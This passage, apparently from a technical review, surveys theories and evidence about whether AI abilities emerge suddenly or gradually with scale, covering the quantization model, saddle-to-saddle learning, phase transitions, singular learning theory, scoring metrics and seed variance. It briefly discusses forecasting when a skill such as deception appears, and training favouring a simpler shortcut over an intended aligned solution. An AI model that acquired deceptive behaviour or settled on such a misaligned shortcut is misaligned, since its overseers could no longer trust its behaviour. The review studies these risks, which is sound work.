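The model therefore mainly concerns scale. It extends to training steps if the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often the skill comes up. The model assumes that skills are all-or-nothing, which is best read as an idealisation of steep change.

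### How well the quantization model fits

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on an artificial problem designed to have the right structure, with 500 subtasks. Part of each input indicates which subtask applies, and the rest is a string of 100 random bits. Each subtask uses a different set of three bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks followed the power law with a = 0.4.

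The average loss of small networks on this problem fell roughly as a power law in network size, data and training steps. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, generally earlier for more common subtasks. Within a run, each drop followed a reversed S-curve, so it was steep but continuous.

The exponents fitted less well. The quantization model predicts an exponent of 0.29 for training steps, but the researchers measured about 0.45 because the networks learned rare subtasks faster than the model assumes. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates this exponent, and proposes a "Domino" model in which the exponents for size and steps are equal, as they would be if each skill took about as long to learn as the one before. The Domino model agrees better with published scaling laws, though the paper does not present it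 as a full account of them.

The artificial problem also favours discreteness, because someone who knows two of the three relevant bits can still only guess the answer. For many real skills, though, partial knowledge helps. For example, a model that knows only that the next word is a colour already has a lower loss than one that doesn't.

The results from real language models were more mixed. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on individual tokens across Pythia, a family of open models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion weights (not counting those that encode the vocabulary). The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but on most it improved at several sizes. The researchers borrow terms from genetics and call a prediction "monogenic" if it depends on one skill and "polygenic" if it benefits from many. Models acquire those skills at different scales, so the loss on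 a polygenic prediction falls gradually.

This could be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since enough small skills can reproduce any smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete. They add that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one run at each size, so some of the sudden drops may be noise.

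A convincing test has to identify the skills independently of the loss curves. The same researchers attempted this by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which weights training on each token would change, and in which direction, on the theory that similar changes indicate a shared mechanism. Many of the groups made sense, such as one containing continuations of number sequences. Group sizes fell off as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with the 1.08 implied by the loss curve. This is weak support at best, because the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, and on the artificial problem, where the true exponent was 1.4, the method returned about 1.1.

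A rival explanation of the scaling law involves no discrete skills. If the data lie near a smooth surface with few dimensions, a larger network can approximate the target function on that surface more finely, and the error falls as a power law. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* connects this explanation with the quantization model through percolation theory, the mathematics of how randomly linked points form clusters. In its model, a data set consists either of one dominant surface, which suits smooth function approximation, or of many separate clusters with power-law sizes, which suit discrete skills. So a smooth loss curve alone cannot show which process produced it.

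Frequency is probably not the only thing that determines the order in which skills are learned. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them, so a common skill may be learned later than a rarer one it depends on. It also cites a study that measured loss separately for groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden, as the quantization model would predict.

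Two kinds of observation would count against the model. One is a skill, identified in advance, that trained networks of many sizes have to every intermediate degree and that nobody can break down into all-or-nothing parts. The other is skills appearing in an order that their frequency ranking doesn't predict, even after allowing for prerequisites. Experiments with repeated runs on attention patterns, discussed in a later section, lend some support to discrete skills.

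If the model is right, sudden skills are predictable in principle. Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast the scale at which a skill appears by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. That would considerably weaken the threshold view. But it is unclear how to measure how often a skill such as deception helps predict text, and the method may not extend to skills that come from reinforcement learning.

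### Plateaus and rapid drops in deep linear networks

The quantization model assumes that skills arrive suddenly. Deep linear networks, a much simpler kind of network, show how gradient descent can produce this by itself. Each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. Several such layers in a row are equivalent to one, so adding layers doesn't let the network compute anything new, but it does change how the network learns. Saxe and colleagues showed this by solving the equations of training exactly in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2013).

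The smallest example has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and multiplies its input by their product, u = w₁w₂. Suppose the correct multiplier is s and the loss is ½(s − u)². Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other weight:

change in w₁ per unit of time = w₂ × (s − u)

and likewise for w₂. When both weights are tiny, both changes are tiny too. If the weights start out equal, the product obeys

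change in u per unit of time = 2u × (s − u)

This is the equation for an S-shaped curve. At first u is close to zero and grows at a rate proportional to its size, so it barely changes for a long time. It then rises quickly and levels off at s.

The point where both weights are zero is a saddle point. The loss has no slope there, but the point isn't a minimum because the loss falls if both weights grow together. Training that starts nearby takes a long time to move away.

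A larger linear network has many such multipliers. Each corresponds to one pattern of association between inputs and outputs, and its s measures how strong that pattern is in the data. Under suitable starting conditions, the multipliers develop independently. The table shows three of them, all starting from u = 0.000001.

| Strength s | 10% learned at time | 50% learned | 90% learned | Loss removed |
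|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 2 |
| 1 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 0.5 |

The total loss starts at 10.5, drops to about 2.5, stays there for a while, drops to about 0.5, and then approaches zero. Each plateau corresponds to another saddle point, where the network has learned the stronger patterns and has barely started on the next, so researchers call this saddle-to-saddle learning. With thousands of patterns of gradually declining strength, the steps would overlap and the total loss would look smooth.

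Depth causes the stages. With a single layer, u approaches s at a rate that does not depend on u, and every pattern in the example would be half learned at time 0.7. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), also by Saxe and colleagues, compares the two cases. Deep networks learn each pattern along an S-shaped curve and learn strong patterns well before weak ones, while shallow networks improve fastest at the start and then more and more slowly.

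This theory concerns training time within one run, and everything in it is continuous. The slope of u never exceeds s²/2, however small the starting weights are. Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau but not the rise, so an observer cannot infer from the plateau's length how fast the rise will be. However, u doubles steadily throughout the plateau, so anyone who could measure it directly would see a straight line on a logarithmic plot and could predict the rise.

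The exact solutions hold only for linear networks, which cannot learn most of the capabilities that people study in AI. *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* (2023) analyses nonlinear two-layer networks on simple artificial data, and describes how plateaus arise near regions where different weights have the same effect. It also describes results in which kernel regression, which has no layers to train, shows plateaus and sudden drops, so a plateau does not prove that training has been near a saddle point.

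Researchers could test the explanation by varying the size of the starting weights. If making them a thousand times smaller did not change the length of the plateau, a different mechanism would have to be responsible. Networks that regularly learned weak patterns before strong ones would also be evidence against the explanation, unless the strong patterns depended on the weak ones.

### Phase transitions and finite networks

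Researchers often call a sudden gain in ability a phase transition, a term from statistical physics. In physics, it means a qualitative change in the overall state of a system with very many interacting parts, which happens when a control parameter crosses a critical value. For example, the water molecules in a kettle form a liquid until the temperature reaches the boiling point, when they start to form a gas. Physicists track the change with an order parameter, a single number that describes the overall state.

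*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) describes two main types of phase transition. In a first-order transition the order parameter jumps, as the density of water does when it boils. In a second-order transition it moves continuously away from zero, as the magnetisation of iron does when the metal cools below its critical temperature. In the simplest theory of magnets, magnetisation grows as the square root of the distance below the critical temperature, so its rate of change with temperature has no upper bound near that point.

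These descriptions are exact only for infinitely large systems. In equilibrium, the probability of each state of a system is proportional to e^(−E/T), where E is the energy of the state and T is the temperature in suitable units. If the number of states is finite, every average quantity is a ratio of two finite sums of such terms. Each term varies smoothly with T, so the ratio does too, and a singularity can appear only in the limit of infinite size.

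A simplified system shows how this limit works. Suppose N parts can together be in state A or state B, and let δ be the advantage of B per part, which the control parameter shifts from negative to positive. The probability of finding the system in B is

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Nδ))

This is the logistic curve again, with N determining its steepness. The probability climbs from 10% to 90% over a range of δ about 4.4/N wide, which is 0.44 for ten parts and 0.0000044 for a million. The maximum slope is N/4, which is finite for any given N but grows without limit as N increases. A glass of water has more than 10²⁴ molecules, so its boiling is a crossover too steep for any thermometer to distinguish from a true discontinuity.

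Neural networks have far fewer parts, and they are not in equilibrium while they train. According to Hong and Hong, Bahri and colleagues warn in a review that "phase transition" is a metaphor in deep learning for this reason. The proof above does not carry over directly, but its conclusion still holds over training time. A finite network can change extremely fast during training, but it has no true singularity because gradient descent takes small steps.

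*Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a transition of this kind in a solvable model. A single layer of weights starts out random and learns to imitate a "teacher" layer that contains one pattern. The eigenvalues of a matrix computed from the weights measure how strongly the layer acts along different directions. In a large random matrix, the eigenvalues fill a continuous band. As training continues, the band shrinks and the learned pattern strengthens, until one eigenvalue separates from the band. The leading direction of the matrix lines up with the pattern only after this separation.

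We can use their equations to compare this with the loss. For a square matrix with a starting variance parameter of 1 and a step size of 0.01, the eigenvalue separates at about step 69. The expected loss falls by 2% at every step, with no kink at step 69, so the pattern's emergence is visible in a plot of the eigenvalues but not in the loss curve. Park and colleagues derived this for large matrices, a linear model and unlimited data. Their simulations of nonlinear networks on real data show similar behaviour.

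If a sudden improvement is the finite version of a phase transition, it should narrow predictably as the system grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* includes a method for testing this, finite-size scaling, among its tools for analysing emergence. A transition that stayed equally wide in networks ten and a hundred times larger would be a steep crossover, not a phase transition. Hong and Hong report an abrupt change in the words produced by a small language model with 3.6 million weights, at a stage of training where the loss curve showed nothing unusual. Results from one model size cannot show whether the change would narrow in larger models.

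*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses the infinite limit differently. It defines emergent intelligence as the behaviour that a model approaches as its size, data and training steps all go to infinity, if such a limit exists. Shu and colleagues prove that the limit exists only if the layers meet a convergence condition and, beyond some depth, no layer moves two inputs further apart. Under this definition, real models never cross a threshold but get closer to the limit, at rates that Shu and colleagues identify with scaling laws. The definition is coherent, but it does not address whether a particular skill will appear between one model and the next.

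### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, explains sudden change as a switch between a simple, fairly accurate solution and a more complex, more accurate one. Roughly speaking, a model is singular if its weights can change without changing the function it computes. The two-weight network above is singular because doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves their product the same. The weights of a large neural network can change in many such ways, so the number of weights is a poor measure of how complex the trained network is.

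Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define a better one. Start from a solution, meaning a set of weights where the loss is at a local minimum, and consider all nearby settings whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of that minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume they occupy. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks approximately as

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. (In some cases the exact formula also has a logarithmic factor.) In words, it measures how quickly the room for error disappears as one demands more accuracy. It is also approximately the number of additional bits needed to specify the solution each time the tolerance halves.

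Lau and colleagues give two examples with two weights each. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², a round bowl, λ is 1. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, which has long flat valleys, λ is 1/4. Making the tolerance 16 times stricter reduces the volume 16-fold in the bowl but only 2-fold in the valleys. A low coefficient therefore indicates a simple solution whose weights can change in many ways with little effect on the loss. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, λ is always d/2, so λ distinguishes solutions only in singular models.

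The theory uses λ to compare solutions. It deals with Bayesian inference, which gives every possible setting of the weights a probability according to how well it fits n examples. The total probability near a solution is proportional to e^(−F), where approximately

F = n × loss + λ × log n

The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises complexity. Since n grows much faster than log n, accuracy matters more and more as the data accumulate. A simple solution therefore dominates at first, and a more accurate, complex one takes over when

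n / log n = (difference in λ) / (difference in loss)

Suppose the simple solution has a λ of 10, the complex one has a λ of 30, and the complex one's loss is lower by 0.02. The right side is 1,000, and the switch happens at about 9,100 examples.

| Examples | 8,000 | 8,900 | 9,100 | 9,300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the complex solution | 0.0000003% | 2% | 42% | 96% |

These figures ignore smaller terms in the formula, but they show that the change is continuous and very steep. Someone who examined typical solutions at 8,000 examples would not find the complex one, but they could have calculated when the switch would happen if they had known both losses and both coefficients.

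*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies this to alignment. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so the intended solution may be complex, while a shortcut that fits most of the training data may be much simpler. The shortcut can then dominate at any realistic amount of data, even if only the intended solution fits the data perfectly. In the paper's example, more data eventually causes a sudden switch to the intended solution. By the same mathematics, the switch would be for the worse if the aligned solution were the simpler one.

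The theorems concern the number of examples in Bayesian inference, whereas real networks learn by gradient descent. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Applying the theory to a training run requires assuming that more training steps have an effect similar to that of more examples. They cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which small networks first approached a simpler, general solution and then settled on a more complex one that had memorised its training tasks. This result is encouraging, but it does not prove that the two processes match.

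Measuring λ in a real network is also difficult. Lau and colleagues estimate it by making many small random changes to the weights and recording how much the loss rises on average. They checked the method on linear networks with up to 100 million weights, for which the correct value is known from theory. In an image classifier, they found that larger learning rates and smaller batches of data led to lower values of λ and better accuracy on new images, even though most of the training losses had fallen to about zero. So λ can differ between networks whose training losses are nearly the same. But its definition requires a local minimum, and training often stops before reaching one. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) points out that the usual estimators need an extra ad hoc term to handle this, and many sampling passes to converge.

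The theory would lose support if networks often changed their behaviour suddenly with no change in λ. Researchers have begun to check this by measuring λ during training. A network that moved from a complex solution to a simpler one that was at least as accurate on the training data would also be hard for the theory to explain. According to the formula, the simpler solution should have dominated from the start, so the delay would have to come from the path gradient descent takes through the weights.

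## Comparisons across model sizes and the choice of metric

In the theories in the previous section, a skill can appear suddenly while the average loss falls smoothly. To find out whether this happens in real language models, researchers give the same test to models of different sizes and plot the scores, usually with one training run per size. The first of these plots started the dispute about emergence, much of which concerns how to score a test.

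### The first lists of emergent abilities

One early source of plots of score against model size was BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many contributors. The BIG-bench team described the shape of each curve with two numbers. "Linearity" is high if the score rises steadily with model size, and "breakthroughness" is high if the score stays low and then leaps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that the tasks with high breakthroughness included naming chemical elements, detecting figures of speech and a modified form of arithmetic. The leaps disappeared when the BIG-bench team gave partial credit.

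*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected similar results from five model families and listed 137 emergent abilities. In many of the tests, the prompt contained a few solved examples and the model had to solve a new one without further training. GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion weights had almost no success at adding three-digit numbers or multiplying two-digit ones. LaMDA, a Google model, needed 68 billion weights to succeed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion weights did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

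An instructive case is Word in Context, a test in which a model has to decide whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the major architectural changes they had proposed, so the lack of improvement up to GPT-3's size had misled them about what more scaling could do.

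Wei and colleagues also raised the problem of scoring. On six BIG-bench tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answers, which improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They still thought that a lack of partial credit could at best partly explain the jumps in scores, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the answer has no parts to give credit for.

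### How all-or-nothing scoring steepens a curve

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the scoring problem into a general objection. They found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-bench appeared under just two metrics. Exact string match gives a point only if the whole answer is correct, and multiple choice grade gives one only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. A model can therefore improve a great deal without gaining a point under either metric.

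Suppose an answer has L tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Its exact-match score is then p^L, while the average number of wrong tokens is L × (1 − p). For a ten-token answer:

| Accuracy per token | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.1% | 11% | 60% |
| Wrong tokens per answer | 5 | 2 | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls linearly as p rises, but exact match barely rises at first and then climbs steeply. Its slope is L × p^(L−1). At p = 0.5, one more percentage point of accuracy per token adds only 0.02 points to the exact-match score. At p = 0.95, it adds about 6.3. The slope never exceeds L, which is 10 in this example, so exact match can make a rise up to ten times steeper but cannot turn a continuous change into a discontinuous one.

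The same formula predicts where the rise will occur. The loss per token is −log(p), so the exact-match score equals e^(−L × loss) and reaches 37% when the loss falls to 1/L. Longer answers therefore need a lower loss, and usually a larger model. This fits the GPT-3 results that Schaeffer and colleagues examined, where the curves looked sharpest for the longest answers.

Small test sets make the problem worse, because a model that rarely succeeds will usually score zero on them. Schaeffer and colleagues used larger tests and found that the smaller GPT-3 models did arithmetic better than chance. They also replaced exact match with token edit distance, which counts the tokens that differ from the correct answer, and the curves became much smoother. In image models, they deliberately produced apparent emergence. Nobody had claimed emergent abilities for large vision models, and Stanford HAI attributes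 this to the gentler metrics that vision researchers use.

Berti and colleagues find this case less convincing. If a model answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487, only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also point out that Schaeffer and colleagues drew some of the smooth curves on a logarithmic vertical axis, where a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. Both criticisms are fair, but they concern how useful the answers are. For forecasting, a logarithmic axis is often better because it shows progress among models that almost always fail.

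Researchers also disagree about how to define a jump. In their survey of BIG-bench, Schaeffer and colleagues called a curve emergent if the gap between its highest and lowest scores was more than 100 times the median gap between neighbouring models. Berti and colleagues consider this too strict. In their example, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, and the ratio is only 85/10, or 8.5. But the gradual logistic curve from the first section, sampled at nine sizes, has a ratio of about 8.7. The ratio depends heavily on the number of models, since a straight line gives 3 with four models and 8 with nine. Any fixed cut-off low enough to count Berti and colleagues' example as a jump would therefore also count the gradual curve.

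### Jumps under continuous metrics

The scoring method can easily explain one widely cited jump. Berti and colleagues report that accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% for a model with 6 billion weights, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If the answer has three digits, all of which must be right, and errors in each digit are independent, these scores correspond to accuracies per digit of 22%, 43% and 93%. Accuracy per digit therefore rose by about 19 percentage points per doubling of size between the first two models and 13 between the last two, so progress per digit may have slowed while the score rose sharply. The calculation is rough because carrying makes errors in one digit depend on another.

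Berti and colleagues list four tasks on which performance rose sharply even with partial credit: modified arithmetic, chemical elements, French-to-English translation and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet. However, the jumps on the first two disappeared under the BIG-bench team's finer scoring, so the result seems to depend on which form of partial credit researchers choose. BLEU, the usual metric for translation, compares word sequences with a reference translation. Wei and colleagues found that it, too, can stay flat while the loss improves.

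Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion weights, using the same architecture, tokenizer, and mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks, in some cases at many points during training, and plotted the scores against loss instead of size.

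Models of different sizes performed about equally well when their losses matched, even if the small model had trained for a long time and the large one only briefly. On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which consist of exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, the models stayed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

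Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for the two exam benchmarks with continuous metrics. The average probability that the models gave to the correct option also stayed at chance level until the models reached the same loss. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used, improved somewhat before that point. This score is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest, so lower is better. But Du and colleagues argue that a better Brier score does not necessarily mean that a model is better at the task. On a question with four options, a model that is fully confident in a random option scores 1.5 on average, and one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its Brier score just by becoming less confident.

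The result rules out the simplest version of the scoring objection, since scores on a continuous metric can also stay flat and then start to rise. It does not show a true jump, because scores climbed gradually once the loss was below 2.2. But the curve still bends there, so extrapolating from the flat part would miss the rise. The 2.2 value applies only to this training text and tokenizer.

Models with equal loss can differ in ability when their training data differ. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues, who continued to train Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, on new languages. One version trained only on the new language and another on a mixture with 20% English. By the end, both predicted text in the new language equally well, but their test scores differed by as much as seven points. In Basque, the version with English gained eight points between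 training steps 2,000 and 4,000. The version without English made no such gain and had largely lost the ability to learn from examples in its prompt. This seems to mark a limit of Du and colleagues' finding, which they stated only for a fixed body of training text, although Berti and colleagues think it contradicts that finding.

Sharp transitions can also appear in the loss itself. In another study that Berti and colleagues review, Gu and colleagues trained models on web text mixed with a small set of invented biographies. Below a certain model size, or a certain share of biographies in the mixture, the models memorised almost none of the biographies, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Gu and colleagues explain that training uses a network's limited capacity wherever it reduces the loss most, so biographies get no capacity until using it on them would reduce the loss more than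 using it on web text. Researchers can therefore predict the threshold from the smooth scaling law for web text. If the law's exponent is 0.1, a network ten times larger should be able to learn facts that are about 12.6 times rarer.

### Tasks that pay only on completion

An all-or-nothing metric is sometimes appropriate, because a program with one fatal error may be useless. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei argues that objections about metrics do not convincingly debunk emergence. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that the dispute depends on what counts as mastering a task as well as on the mathematical form of the score.

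If a cyberattack takes ten steps and all of them must work, raising the reliability of each step from 80% to 95% increases the chance of success from 11% to 60%. The danger really does grow that fast, but the success rate per step would have given a better warning than the number of completed attacks if someone had identified and measured the steps. Partial-credit metrics are therefore most useful for forecasting, and exact match for estimating the consequences. Schaeffer and colleagues show that steep curves can have gradual causes, but this supports the gradual view only when people can observe those causes in advance.

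### Averages over models and questions

Wei and colleagues looked for tasks with steep curves, so their list can't be used to estimate how common such curves are. The Open LLM Leaderboard provides a broader sample. It was a public database of results for openly available models, all evaluated on the same tests with the same software. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the leaderboard's second version had results for 4,576 models when it closed to submissions in March 2025.

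Kun Sun and Rong Wang analysed two sets of leaderboard results, with 1,186 and 4,569 models and six benchmarks each. Berti and colleagues report that none of the 12 benchmarks showed a sharp transition. Scores changed continuously with model size but did not always rise. Gains became unpredictable above about 7 billion weights on the easier benchmarks and above about 84 billion on the harder ones. Larger models eventually did worse on three of the harder benchmarks.

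*Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* (Sun, Wang and Søgaard, 2024), the original paper on the first set, fits a flexible curve relating the logarithm of the score to the logarithm of model size, with an adjustment for each architecture. This makes abrupt changes hard to detect, because a smooth curve fitted to a step turns the step into a ramp. Also, if each family of models jumps at a different size, the average over many families rises gradually. Du and colleagues give a reason to expect such differences, since models of equal size can have very different losses.

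The sample was also less varied than its size suggests. Fine-tuned models, which are existing models given further training, made up 63% of it, and 54% of the models used the Llama architecture. Only about 2% had more than 35 billion weights. Sun and colleagues conclude that abilities do not appear suddenly because no curve has a flat initial stage, but they also report that MMLU scores did not increase until about 1.3 billion weights. Two of their other benchmarks, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, are among those on which Du and colleagues found steady improvement from the start. The analysis is good evidence that model size alone does not produce sudden jumps across a mixed population, but it provides little evidence about whether scores jump within a single family.

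Averaging over questions can also hide changes in performance. Wu and Lo's *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* divided benchmark questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions first fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and then rose again. At first these opposite trends cancelled out and overall performance stayed flat. It began to climb steeply when performance on the easy questions recovered.

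An average can also hide a decline in one behaviour between generations of models. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared how 49 models handled conversations that called for emotional support. On a ten-point scale for knowing when not to give advice, GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1, but the average over nine such scales fell by only 0.32. An instruction to listen instead of solving the problem raised GPT-5's score by 3.46 points, so the model had not lost the ability. Safety researchers who want to track a particular behaviour need to measure it separately.

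### Predicting the scores of larger models

If abilities develop gradually, it should be possible to predict a large model's score from smaller models. Researchers have had some success, mostly over short distances. Berti and colleagues describe several methods:

- Hu and colleagues let a model attempt a problem repeatedly until it succeeds. This can reveal a success rate of one in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero. They tried it on models with up to 2.4 billion weights.
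- Chen and colleagues first predict a model's loss from its training compute, and then its score from its loss. Their errors were about 5% for a model with 7 billion weights and 10% for one with 13 billion.
- Snell and colleagues fine-tune small models on the task itself, which makes the ability appear at a smaller scale. They use the size of this shift to predict when larger models will have the ability without fine-tuning. The method works up to about four times the scale of the models they observed.

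Ye and colleagues trained a program on past BIG-bench results, and its predictions explained more than 95% of the variation in results left out of its training. The predictions were less accurate for new combinations of model family and task. Emergent abilities were harder to predict than others, but not impossible.

In 2024, Schaeffer and another group of colleagues investigated a difficulty specific to multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 30% and no other option more than 25%, so it scores 1. A larger model gives the correct option 40% but a wrong option 45%, so it scores 0 even though the probability of the correct answer has risen. Predicting the score therefore also requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options, which scaling laws for loss do not provide.

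Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) report in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that some researchers find scores follow a straight line after a simple transformation, while others find emergence or scores that get worse as models grow. A method's success at predicting scores on one set of benchmarks is therefore little reason to trust it on a new ability.

The highest accuracy that models can reach may be easier to predict than a particular model's score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates this ceiling for several benchmarks, using results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The ceilings held for later models, including some from well-known laboratories in late 2025, except on the hardest mathematics benchmark, where several models exceeded them. New training methods for reasoning may be the cause. A reliable ceiling for a dangerous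 skill would be very useful, but the exceptions show that ceilings can hold for most skills and still fail for some.

### Gaps, confounders and chance

Most model families include only a few sizes. GPT-3 had no model between 13 and 175 billion weights, so nobody can tell how its arithmetic improved in that range. Larger collections do not necessarily help. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) combines 285 models from 170 families, fewer than two per family. It puts a fine-tuned model in a different family from the original, but a broader definition of a family would mix differences in training with differences in size.

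Models from different developers also differ in their data, architecture and training methods. PaLM (62 billion weights) beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better data may be one reason. They also note that training models to follow instructions at first seemed to help only above about 68 billion weights, until another group got similar results with a model of 11 billion. The size at which an ability appears is therefore not fixed.

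Test questions may also leak into the training text, which researchers call contamination. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that larger models memorise more of their training data, so scores on a leaked test could rise with size even if the skill being tested did not. Memorisation can also affect answers when no questions have leaked. Berti and colleagues describe a study of the Pythia models in which, as the models grew, answers to trivia questions depended more on how often related phrases appeared in the training text, while answers to mathematical word problems depended on it less.

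Finally, if each model size is trained only once, the result depends partly on chance. Zhao and colleagues found that runs differing only in their random seed can fall into two clusters, those that learned a skill and those that did not. A curve through single runs may therefore jump even if the probability of learning the skill rises gradually with size.

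## Repeated training runs and the role of chance

Researchers can measure how much chance affects a scaling curve by training the same network many times and changing only the random seed. If the scores barely vary, one run per model size is enough.

### Two clusters of outcomes

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, on two simple tasks: counting from one number to another and adding two numbers. They trained the counting networks on problems of length up to 30 and tested them at length 60. For addition, they trained on lengths up to 35 and tested at 40. A network can solve the longer problems only if it has learned a procedure that works beyond its training lengths. They trained 250 networks of each size for counting and 200 for addition, which was practical because no run took more than about six hours on one chip.

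At many sizes the scores were bimodal, with one cluster of networks doing badly on the longer problems and another doing well. The shape of a scaling curve therefore depended on the seed. The accuracy of the counting networks rose steadily with size with seed 205, but stayed low and then jumped with seed 93, although the data and training settings were the same.

All-or-nothing scoring can exaggerate such differences, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes continuously with the network's output probabilities. The addition results still fell into two clusters.

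Highly successful addition networks first appeared at three layers when the researchers varied depth, and at two attention heads per layer when they varied width. (Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text.) Zhao and colleagues call these sizes the minimum capacity for the task, and they were well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded. The change at the minimum was abrupt, and it can't be examined more finely because a network must have a whole number of layers.

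### How a rising chance produces a jump

Suppose that a training run scores 90% on a test if it learns a skill and 5% if it doesn't, and that the chance of learning the skill rises gradually over six model sizes.

| Model size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of learning the skill | 5% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Average score over many runs | 9% | 22% | 39% | 56% | 73% | 86% |
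| Most common score | 5% | 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The most common score jumps by 85 points between sizes 3 and 4, although the chance of success rises only from 40% to 60%. A researcher who trains one model per size has about a 55% chance of seeing scores jump once and never fall as size increases. The jump will most often come between sizes 3 and 4, but it can come anywhere. In nearly all the remaining cases, at least one larger model will score worse than a smaller one.

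The average score rises smoothly, but no individual network scores anywhere near the average of 39%. A useful forecast for a larger model needs both the chance that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run.

In the addition experiment, the most common score jumped, while the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs both rose gradually, except between two and three layers. In the counting experiment, average accuracy fell and then recovered as the networks became wider. The successful runs kept improving throughout, so the dip came from a lower chance of success.

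### Exam questions and grammar

Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues imitated fresh runs. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones in models from the open Qwen2.5 family, then continued training on news text mixed with questions from the MMLU exam. For each mixture, they trained 80 copies of the model with 0.5 billion weights.

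With 5% exam questions in the mixture, most copies scored near zero, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not produce valid answers. With 10%, the copies split into a cluster near zero and a cluster at 25% or higher. Above 20%, every copy scored around chance or better. In the version with 1.5 billion weights, every copy reached that level with only 10% exam questions. When exam questions were scarcer, its copies split in a similar way, in a test with 20 copies per mixture.

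The loss on the exam answers was also bimodal. In a statistical test of the 10% mixture, the probability that a single cluster would look this divided was below 0.001. The ordinary training loss had a single smooth peak, so the runs were split on the skill itself rather than on how well training had gone in general.

The skill was mostly answering in the required format, a much narrower skill than mastering the exam. The copies also shared nearly all their pretrained weights, so the experiment cannot show how far complete pretraining runs would diverge.

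A grammar experiment is more relevant to alignment. Small networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that each fitted two rules. One rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, as English requires, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different results for sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". On these sentences, three-layer networks scored around 70%, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, and some scored 0%. The larger networks were individually more consistent, but different runs learned different rules.

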